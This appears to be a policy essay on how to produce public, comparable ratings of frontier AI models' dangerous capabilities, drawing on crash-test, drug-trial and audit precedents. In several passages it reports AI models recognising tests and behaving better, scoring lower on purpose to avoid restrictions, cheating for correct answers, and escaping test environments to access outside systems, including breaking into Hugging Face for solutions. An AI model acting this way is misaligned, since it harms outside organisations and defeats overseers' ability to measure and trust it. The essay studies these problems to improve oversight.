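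The details of a test matter when comparing companies' results. When OpenAI tested its o3 model on ProtocolQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about laboratory procedures, it made the questions open-ended. That made the test harder and more realistic, but a score on OpenAI's version could not be compared directly with another company's score on the original.

STREAM also sensibly answers the objection that some details are too dangerous to publish. The developer can leave them out if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government institute, which then adds a statement to the report. Readers still have to trust that body, but they don't have to rely only on the developer.

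STREAM scores how well a developer reports its tests, not how safe the model is. A very dangerous model can have an excellent report, and so can a badly designed test if the developer describes it honestly. STREAM also applies only to the tests that appear in a report, so a developer that ran 27 tests could score well by describing one perfectly and omitting the rest. The first version does not cover hacking tests, although McCaslin and colleagues expect it would be relatively straightforward to extend.

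### Testing without permission

Outsiders can test any released model, but how much they learn depends on how it was released. If anyone can download the model, testers can run it on their own computers and train it further so that it stops refusing requests. They can then measure something close to its full ability.

Other models are available only through the developer's service, with safeguards switched on. Suppose one of these models refuses 90 percent of hacking requests and succeeds at half of the rest. It would score 5 percent, although someone who stole the model file or got past the refusals might succeed 50 percent of the time. Such a test can therefore provide good evidence that a model is dangerous, but only poor evidence that it is safe. A public rating could allow for this by presenting each score as the minimum the model can do.

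Developers can also see testers' queries and close their accounts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes legal protection for people who do safety research in good faith and follow accepted practices. Under the code of practice for the EU AI Act, developers of the riskiest general-purpose models are expected to give external evaluators free access, according to Fortune (2026).

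Testers still need a developer's help to examine an unreleased model or a version without safeguards. Unreleased models matter more than unreleased cars because, unlike a prototype locked in a garage, an AI model can cause harm while its developer is still testing it. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorization. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

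Anyone can start rating released models without permission. A rating programme would need a common test, enough money to run it on every important model, and protection for the testers' accounts. Its results would come too late to stop a dangerous release, and nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

### When a model recognises the test

An AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write their defeat device. Developers reward models for good behaviour in many artificial training exercises. Safety tests often share features with these exercises, such as a tidy fictional company or an unusually convenient opportunity to misbehave. A model that has learned to behave well in such settings may act differently in ordinary use.

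Since 2025, developers and outside researchers have reported models writing in their reasoning that a situation looks like a test, and often behaving better when they do. In some experiments, models have deliberately scored lower after reading that a high score would lead to restrictions. Testers therefore cannot assume that every low score reflects a model's real ability. Many of these experiments were contrived, however, and they do not show that a released model has hidden a dangerous ability from official testers.

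A model can also mistake the real world for a test. In the four Claude incidents, testers had told the models they were in a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

Hidden tests are the most familiar remedy. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's measurement agency, tests voluntarily submitted models on unseen data in a closed environment, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026). The first three tasks involve analysing images for quantum science, genomics and public safety. The programme does not rate hazards, but its method would suit hazard tests.

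Keeping test questions secret is difficult if the model runs on its developer's computers. Singh and colleagues point out that a developer that connects its own model to Chatbot Arena receives every question visitors ask it. They also trained a model on different amounts of data from the site and tested it on a set of similar questions. It won 23.5 percent of comparisons when trained on none of the site's data and 49.9 percent when that data made up 70 percent of its training mixture, but it gained little on other tasks. A test may therefore stay secret only until it is first used, unless the tester runs the model on separate computers.

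Keeping test questions secret stops a developer from preparing a model for them, but the model could still detect that they look like a test. Testers therefore also need to vary the setting, as American regulators did when they began driving cars in unannounced patterns. After a model's release, testers can use ordinary accounts and hide a test within realistic tasks.

Suppose testers disguise 200 hacking exercises as routine programming and present another 200, equally hard, as an official test. If the model solves 60 percent of the disguised exercises and 45 percent of the official ones, the gap is about three times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The model might have recognised the official test, or it might have refused more of the openly labelled requests. Counting refusals separately would help distinguish these explanations.

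A legal ban would deal with deliberate cheating, such as a developer identifying testers' accounts and connecting them to a weaker or more cautious version of its model. Lawmakers could also require developers to declare any setting that treats testers differently, as European carmakers must now declare special engine settings.

The ban would be much harder to apply to behaviour that a model had learned by itself. If the law required proof of intent, as an English judge did in the 2026 diesel case, most accidental test recognition would be legal. If it covered any difference in behaviour between testing and use, developers could break it without knowing how to comply. Regulators would also need hidden tests or checks after release to discover a breach, so the ban would be a useful addition to those checks but could not replace them.

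### Who could play the journals' part?

The medical editors controlled publication, which researchers badly wanted. They acted together, and they could refuse a paper without keeping a drug from patients. No one who could play a similar role in AI has all three advantages.

Government buyers could act quickly by refusing to buy a model unless its developer had registered its hazard tests. Brundage and colleagues recommend adding audit requirements to public procurement, with stricter ones for areas such as health and defence. Other customers could still use a model the government rejected. But a defence ministry that wants the most capable model may be tempted to make an exception, and a developer with many private customers can do without the contract.

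Many developers depend on computers rented from cloud providers. Google, Microsoft and Amazon could severely hinder a developer without its own data centres by refusing to rent to it. But Google builds frontier models itself, Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI, and Amazon has invested heavily in Anthropic. They would be judging their own products, partners or rivals, and an agreement among them to refuse a customer could break competition law.

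Insurers were able to help discipline nuclear plants because utilities needed their coverage. Governments could create a similar need for AI developers. Brundage and colleagues want public buyers to require explicit insurance against AI-related risks, and governments to decide quickly whether insurers may exclude those risks from their policies. However, insurers have very little experience from which to price a catastrophe, and the damage could far exceed both the policy limit and the developer's assets. Insurers can also use a hazard score to set a premium without disclosing it.

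Large customers already ask software suppliers for independent security reports. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), the head of a company that sells such assessments describes a new service from AICPA, the American accountants' institute, and AIUC, which certifies AI agents. The service combines a standard security report with technical tests that assessors repeat every three months. This could improve the products that companies buy, but a bank has much more reason to care whether an AI agent will leak its customers' data than whether the same model could help a stranger make a biological weapon.

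A market-access law would put the most pressure on developers because they would have no other legal way to reach a country's customers. But American drug regulators did not want to delay a useful treatment over a missing registry entry, and officials may be equally reluctant to block a popular AI model. A daily fine for overdue results would be easier to use, provided the regulator collected it.

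Publishers of popular rankings resemble the journals more closely than any of these do. Companies want their models to be ranked, as Meta's 27 entries suggest, and nobody loses access to a model if a website leaves it out. The main publishers could agree to list only models whose developers had registered their hazard tests. But they need developers to keep supplying models, and a developer could promote its score on a less demanding site. The threat of exclusion would probably work only if the leading publishers made it together.

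### An industry body

The authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could give auditors a common method, but it would start with fewer advantages than the nuclear industry's inspectors. AI developers share some risk, since a catastrophe caused by one company's model could bring strict rules for all of them. But people would probably keep using AI afterwards, and a competitor might gain the responsible company's customers. A utility could not expect to profit in the same way from another company's nuclear accident.

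The industry also has no strong regulator ready to intervene. Executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a safety accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The accord says that developers of frontier models should monitor the models' capabilities, have an internal team check their controls, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and give oversight to an independent board committee. Mascellino notes that the accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

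The planned authority has no announced power to exclude a company, and it would also need secure funding. If three or four large developers pay for most of it, any one of them could seriously damage it by leaving. A levy that companies must pay for several years, whatever their results, would reduce this risk.

Control of the board matters too. The authority could follow FINRA, the brokers' regulator, in giving public members more board seats than industry members. It would also need clear rules on conflicts of interest. 李 reports that the planners have considered Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, as possible scientific advisers, though they had not approached everyone on their list. Barnes and Christiano have relevant expertise, but the authority might certify METR and would set standards for OpenAI.

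Since even a well-run authority might keep its scores private, outsiders would still need to test released models themselves.

### One national rule in exchange for disclosure

Chemical companies accepted a federal disclosure rule when they faced a growing number of different state rules. AI developers face less of this pressure so far. About twelve states had chemical labelling laws by 1983, whereas the Federation of American Scientists lists recent AI laws in California, New York and Connecticut. California and New York impose similar duties on frontier developers, so a company can use much of the same work to comply with both. Developers would have more reason to bargain if several states required different tests.

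*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that how California carries out its law will affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad. If California required results in a standard form, other states could copy the requirement, and Congress would have a tested rule to adopt.

Congress could offer developers a single set of federal requirements in place of state laws if they register tests and publish comparable results. If Congress overrides the state laws first and leaves disclosure for later, developers will have less reason to accept disclosure requirements. The federal rule should replace state rules only on the matters it covers, since some workers lost stronger state protections when the federal chemical rule took effect.

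Some proposals offer companies a different benefit. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* promotes a system in which the government sets safety goals and licensed private organisations check whether AI systems meet them. Companies that volunteer would receive a recognised sign of approval and "legal clarity". If that clarity includes protection from lawsuits, developers could benefit greatly while the public might get only a certificate. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than people.

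### Who chooses the auditor?

Independent auditors could see what public testers cannot, including unreleased models and internal records. California and dozens of countries want compulsory AI audits, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). The White House accord also calls for outside assessment, but Desai points out that it does not define who may assess or what makes an assessor independent. One developer could hire a demanding auditor while another hired the firm that designed its controls, and both could say they had kept their promise.

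*Frontier AI Auditing* is the most detailed of the proposals. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a company's security, management and internal use of AI as well as its models. They define four assurance levels, based on how much confidence an audit can provide. The first matches the best current practice and would be the starting point for every frontier developer. They recommend that the most advanced companies soon adopt the second, at which auditors see more private information and rely less on what the company tells them. The top two levels are not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

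These levels measure how thorough an audit is, not how hazardous the model is, so a company could receive a very thorough audit of an extremely dangerous model. The auditors would publish a summary or a redacted report and give the full version to the board and sometimes to regulators. A ranking would require the auditors to run the same capability tests at every company and publish the scores.

Brundage and colleagues propose several protections against weak audits. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving to or from jobs in the AI industry, and their findings would expire when important facts changed. A non-profit body with government-approved standards, modelled on the board that oversees auditors of American public companies, would supervise the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations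 that assess AI companies and might gain business from these proposals, but that doesn't make the protections less sensible.

The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from participating companies and assign an auditor to each job. Developers could then no longer shop around for the most generous auditor, as bond issuers can with credit rating agencies.

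But companies would join the fee scheme voluntarily, so a developer that expected a bad result could stay out, and one that received a bad result might leave. The clearinghouse would work better if governments bought models only from participants or if the law made participation compulsory.

Singapore has taken a more modest approach. The AI Verify Foundation, which belongs to a government agency, planned to start accrediting private testing firms in the third quarter of 2026, according to GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026). An earlier trial scheme tested 30 AI applications from 14 sectors. Accreditation could help hospitals, banks and employers find a competent tester for the systems they use. It would not show which frontier model was most dangerous, because it would certify the testers and leave customers to decide what to test.

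Auditors also need political trust, especially when there are few experienced ones. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their links to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters have funded much of the work on AI risk. Such links do not make a test wrong, and publishing the method and having a second auditor repeat a sample of tests would let critics judge the results without trusting the people who produced them.

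### How well each mechanism transfers

The mechanisms below are in order, starting with the one that could most easily produce public, comparable scores.

| Mechanism | Who would hold the power | What already exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing released models without consent | Independent testers | Public access to many models, and some outside tests | One common test, steady funding and legal protection |
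| Registering tests in advance | Testers who hold the exercises | Reporting standards such as STREAM | A penalty for developers that do not take part |
| Hidden and varied tests | Government or independent testers | Secret test sets | A reliable way to prevent or detect test recognition |
| A gatekeeper | Government buyers, regulators or popular rankings | Purchasing power and some disclosure laws | A shared refusal to accept unregistered results |
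| One national rule in exchange for disclosure | Congress | A few state laws | Enough pressure on developers to bargain |
| Assigned auditors | A clearinghouse or regulator | Proposals and a small number of experienced evaluators | Compulsory participation and published scores |
| An industry body | The developers themselves | A plan and voluntary promises | A regulator in reserve and a power to exclude |

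Testing released models ranks first because it can begin without a new law or the developers' agreement. Registration is nearly as practical, but if developers can ignore the register, they will leave out the results they most want to hide. Hidden tests rank third because secrecy is more reliable at keeping developers from preparing a model for the test than at keeping the model from recognizing that it is being tested.

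A gatekeeper would make the first three mechanisms much more effective. It ranks below them because the organisations with enough power have other reasons to want AI models or to stay on good terms with the developers. A national bargain could create that power by law, but only if state rules first become troublesome enough for developers to accept it.

Auditors and an industry body rank low here because both can do useful work without telling the public which model is the most dangerous. They would rank higher if the aim were to find faults inside companies.

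## What makes dangerous capability harder to rate than a car or a drug?

A high score for dangerous capability can attract customers, and most of the people at risk are not customers. The score also does not show how dangerous a model is in practice, because that depends on its safeguards too. A single ranking therefore cannot work as crash-test stars do, by steering buyers toward safer products, but testers can still publish comparable scores for capability and for safeguards.

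### When a bad score is good publicity

A one-star crash rating doesn't help a carmaker sell cars, but a high hazard rating could help a developer sell an AI model. A model that is good at breaking into computers is usually good at programming too, and many customers want that.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how closely hazardous knowledge tracks general ability in 26 chat models. They combined each model's results on twelve ordinary benchmarks into one score for general ability, then compared it with the model's scores on multiple-choice tests of hazardous knowledge. The rank correlation was 0.88 for biology, 0.81 for chemistry and 0.86 for cybersecurity, where 1 would mean identical rankings. For comparison, the maths sections of America's two main college admission tests correlate at about 0.82. The correlation may be weaker for today's hacking tests, since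 the study used 2024 models answering written questions.

Some developers already advertise their models' scores on dangerous capabilities. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the Chinese company Z.ai published GLM-5.3's results on two hacking benchmarks two weeks before releasing the model for download.

Critics suspected Anthropic of something similar in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. Fortune's *Anti-AI sentiment is rising and it's starting to turn violent* (2026) called fear "pretty effective marketing", though it conceded that this fear might be justified. In *The AI Mythos*, Naureckas (2026) quotes another critic as saying that Ford's chief executive doesn't frighten people about a new pickup truck.

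Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered in October that the company had Mythos-class models in February but held back their general release until June, when it had stronger safeguards. According to Constantin (2026), in *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top*, he said the delay had probably lost Anthropic much of a lead of several months. This does not settle the question of motive, because a company can lose sales through a delay and still gain prestige from the reason it gives.

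Mythos Preview's hacking ability was real. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen. But few outsiders could check this in April. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes a friend in cybersecurity who complained that Anthropic was announcing a powerful model that "you can't evaluate" yourself. An independent rating would have helped, because it can show whether a warning is true or exaggerated.

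The best reply to the advertising objection is that customers already know which models are strongest. If hazard scores follow general ability so closely, most buyers would learn little from a hazard ranking that they couldn't learn from existing leaderboards. Testers could also publish how far a model's hazard score is above or below what its general ability predicts, to give credit to developers that have removed dangerous knowledge from their models.

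Safeguards deserve a separate score, and a good one would be worth advertising. Ren and colleagues found that stronger models were slightly worse at resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), with correlations between −0.28 and −0.43. A developer therefore can't earn a good safeguards score just by building a more capable model.

### The people at risk are not the buyers

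Euro NCAP's scores for protecting pedestrians, who were not the carmakers' customers, had much less effect than its scores for protecting the people inside the car. The problem is worse with AI because a few customers, unlike car buyers, want the hazard. A criminal, for example, may well look for the model with the highest hacking score.

Consumer choice will therefore put little pressure on developers. A hospital cannot choose which model an attacker uses against it.

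But the hospital could still use a rating as a warning. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the best closed models, which people can use only through the developer, with open ones, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. The open models AISI tested in 2026 performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months in 2025. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare before attackers can get similar abilities without the safeguards.

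Four months is enough time to install software updates but often not enough to replace old equipment. A warning is also much less useful to people who can't act on it, such as householders facing an engineered disease. For those hazards, a regulator or another organisation with power over the developer has to apply the pressure.

### Capability is not the same as risk

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that an impressive skill becomes dangerous only when it weakens a real obstacle to harm for a particular person or group. It cites a study in which non-experts using a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for recovering a virus, compared with people using only the internet. But in a laboratory trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether people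 completed the practical work. A rating based on written plans would have made such models look more dangerous than the laboratory trial did.

Safeguards can reverse a ranking. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026). In one test, each model had to build a working attack on a known flaw in part of the Chrome browser. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Vonk's *Open weights, no brakes* (2026). The difference could easily be chance.

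The safeguards differed much more. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time in simulated tests, while the same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. A limited test can't rule out successful attacks, so the example below uses an imaginary closed model that is as capable as Mythos Preview and has safeguards that fail 5 percent of the time.

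| Model | Successes in 410 attempts, ignoring safeguards | How often an attacker gets past the safeguards | Expected successes with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary closed model | 56 | 5% | About 3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 50 | 64 to 100% | 32 to 50 |

The closed model ranks first on capability but is far less useful to an attacker. It would also rank first on usefulness to attackers only if they got past its safeguards more than 57 percent of the time (32 ÷ 56).

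This assumes the attacker tries to get past the safeguards once per task. Someone who made 20 independent attempts would have a 64 percent chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰), and the closed model would lose its advantage. Its safety therefore depends on the developer noticing repeated attempts and closing the account. Nobody can do that once a model is running on an attacker's own computer. Vonk puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200, so an open model's score with safeguards should be close to its full capability, however often it refuses in an ordinary test.

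Anthropic was judging a competitor. The US government's testers at CAISI had already called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, but the figures on its safeguards come from Anthropic alone. Z.ai had said it added several layers of protection, so an independent test of the safeguards would be especially useful.

Even a score that accounts for safeguards does not predict how many attacks will happen. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert observed that more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). That is a short time, and victims may not know which model an attacker used. The capabilities that help attackers also help defenders. Fasano and colleagues say that the organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

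Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose measuring *uplift*, the rate at which people succeed at a task with a model divided by the rate at which they succeed with ordinary tools. If a model raises novices' success rate from 1 to 5 percent, the ratio is 5. If it raises experts' rate from 40 to 60 percent, the ratio is only 1.5, although the experts gain 20 percentage points and the novices gain 4. Which increase is more dangerous depends on how many novices and experts want to do harm, and no test of the model can measure that.

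### How much can testers safely publish?

Unlike a photograph of a wrecked Rover, a full record of a successful hacking test might help someone hurt people, and so might a detailed account of how testers got past a model's safeguards. CSIS recommends that developers disclose enough about their methods for auditors to check them, but no instructions that would enable misuse.

Publishing only a grade discloses the least, but it can hide large improvements. If the "high" grade covers success rates from 25 to 50 percent, a model that improves from 26 to 49 percent keeps the same grade, although it succeeds nearly twice as often. Narrower ranges would show that improvement without implying a meaningful difference between models that score 12 and 14 percent.

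CAISI published more detailed results for Kimi K3, another open Chinese model. It reported the number of tasks on which the model reached each milestone in building an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. Readers can see how far the model gets and compare it with others without needing the exploits themselves. For hacking, this seems a better compromise than a single grade. I would be more cautious about biology, where showing which step a model helps with could be useful to an attacker, and there may be no fix as quick as a software update.

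Delaying publication works well for details of a particular flaw, which testers can publish after the software's maker has fixed it, but less well for scores. If open models are four to seven months behind closed ones, a score held back for six months may appear after an equally capable model is already free to download.

A ranking could still show criminals which model to use, but it would only save them some effort, since they can try released models themselves and developers already publish flattering scores. Defenders would learn more from it because they have less reason to test every model.

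Drug companies also said that disclosure would reveal too much, but they were mostly protecting their commercial plans. Disclosing details of an AI model's dangerous capabilities could help an attacker harm the public, so the objection deserves more weight for AI. Developers have good reason to withhold instructions an attacker could use, but that risk is a poor reason to withhold every score.

### Scores depend on effort, and tests wear out

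Two competent laboratories that crash the same car in the same way should get similar results, but they can get very different results from the same AI model if one puts more effort into elicitation.

AISI gave each model five attempts at short hacking tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens, or word fragments, per attempt. Its longer tests on simulated networks allowed up to 100 million tokens. A run of that length cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker with $85 could run DeepSeek's model about 71 times. Giving every model the same number of tokens and giving each the same budget are both fair in some sense, but they could produce different rankings.

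Results also depend on the kind of task. Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 on AISI's short tasks, but on a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. AISI also says it probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it did not try to get each model's best performance.

A model can also reach correct answers by cheating, so testers have to check how it succeeded as well as count its successes. The testing company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 had cheated on some of the answers it got right, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026).

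An AI model that cheats on a test can harm outsiders. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models taking an internal hacking test had escaped from their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the solutions. A crash laboratory can protect bystanders with a wall, but testing the strongest AI models safely requires much better isolation, which raises the cost and reduces the number of organisations that can do it.

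Hacking tests also become too easy very quickly. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) that his company's AI agents had beaten every public hacking benchmark within four weeks, with help from extra training and human experts. Slater sells AI-run security testing, so he has a reason to call the public tests useless, but government testers have seen equally fast progress. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat one of the UK institute's weakly defended networks. On 1 December, the institute reported that two OpenAI models had beaten its hardest one.

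New tests are expensive. Chris Canal, an evaluator, was asked to build a benchmark from serious unpublished software flaws. He told Axios in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Forty flaws would cost $2 million to $4 million, which is less than the €8 million a year that Euro NCAP spent on average in its first two decades, so the industry could afford them. But each flaw loses much of its value as a test once it becomes public, and a responsible tester would want the software's maker to fix it.

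Studies of people using AI can take months, while models change from week to week. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest running cheaper tests on a new model and using past studies to predict its uplift from the results. New human trials would serve as occasional checks, or be run when the prediction is worrying. This is practical, but the prediction may fail for a model with a new kind of ability.

Testers can still compare models by agreeing on a standard effort, publishing results at several budgets and dating every score. They can also measure how much a success costs, not only whether the model succeeds. If every leading model can break into a network, but doing so costs $10,000 with one and $200 with another, the test still separates them. But Euro NCAP's three years between revisions would be far too long for an AI rating.

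### Rival countries and governments that want the capability

A rating programme that covered only American developers would miss many important models. *Red Lines* (2026), a report on Chinese AI and American security, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release formidable systems with open weights. American companies could reasonably complain if they alone had to accept tests and restrictions.

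Open-weight models are the easiest to rate without the developer's consent. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which reported on safeguards separately from capability, found that the model's hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6. This matches AISI's result on short tasks, so two governments using their own tests reached similar conclusions. But they are allies, and a Chinese official might trust neither. Results from a Chinese tester would make the comparison more convincing.

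Public concern may also have some effect across borders. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, said Z.ai's delay was the first time they knew of that a Chinese company had publicly cited safety as its reason for withholding a model's weights. The weak safeguards that Anthropic found suggest the delay achieved less than Z.ai hoped.

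Closed models are harder to rate. If a government or company in a rival country keeps a model for its own use, foreign testers cannot buy or download it. A public ranking will leave out such models, even though they may be the most dangerous.

Governments may also want some of the dangerous capabilities they rate. An intelligence service, for example, may want a model that can break into foreign networks, whereas a road safety agency has no reason to want a dangerous car. A high score could then bring a developer a contract instead of a restriction. In the summer of 2026, American agencies were setting up a classified process for measuring frontier models' capabilities. There are good reasons to keep test questions secret, but a government that also keeps the scores secret can hide how much it values a dangerous capability. This is a reason to have several testers, including some outside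 government, as there were for cars.

Testing companies find it harder to stay independent when only a few developers build the strongest models. Irregular, for example, works closely with OpenAI and Anthropic, and a testing company that loses one large client may lose a substantial part of its income. But having so few developers also means that a well-funded programme could test every important model, as Euro NCAP managed about 40 cars a year.

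### Which differences defeat a public ranking?

| Difference | Did earlier industries make a similar objection? | Effect on a public ranking |
|---|---|---|
| A high score can attract customers | No, carmakers feared that bad scores would drive them away | Changes the design: safeguards need their own score |
| The victims are mostly not the buyers | Not as an objection, but pedestrian scores had the same weakness | Defeats pressure through sales, but not use as a warning |
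| Capability is not risk | Partly, since carmakers said that a test covered only one kind of crash | Defeats a single order from safest to most dangerous |
| Details can help attackers | Drug companies made a weaker version about trade secrets | Changes how much testers publish, and when |
| Scores depend on effort, and tests soon become too easy | Yes, carmakers called crash tests unrealistic | Changes the design: scores need dates, budgets and frequent new tests |
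| Some models are secret or foreign, and governments may want the capability | No close parallel | Defeats a complete ranking, but not one of released models |

Most research found that highly rated cars protected people better on real roads, so carmakers were wrong to say that an unrealistic test could not be useful. AI developers who dismiss every hacking test as artificial make the same mistake.

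Researchers could check car crash ratings because police recorded which car models had crashed and who was hurt. After an AI-assisted attack, investigators often cannot tell which AI model the attacker used, and the worst disasters that AI ratings are meant to prevent have not happened. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that the case for such evaluations rests heavily on assumptions about how to measure and predict capabilities. Crash ratings also rested on assumptions at first, but within a few years there were enough real crashes to test them.
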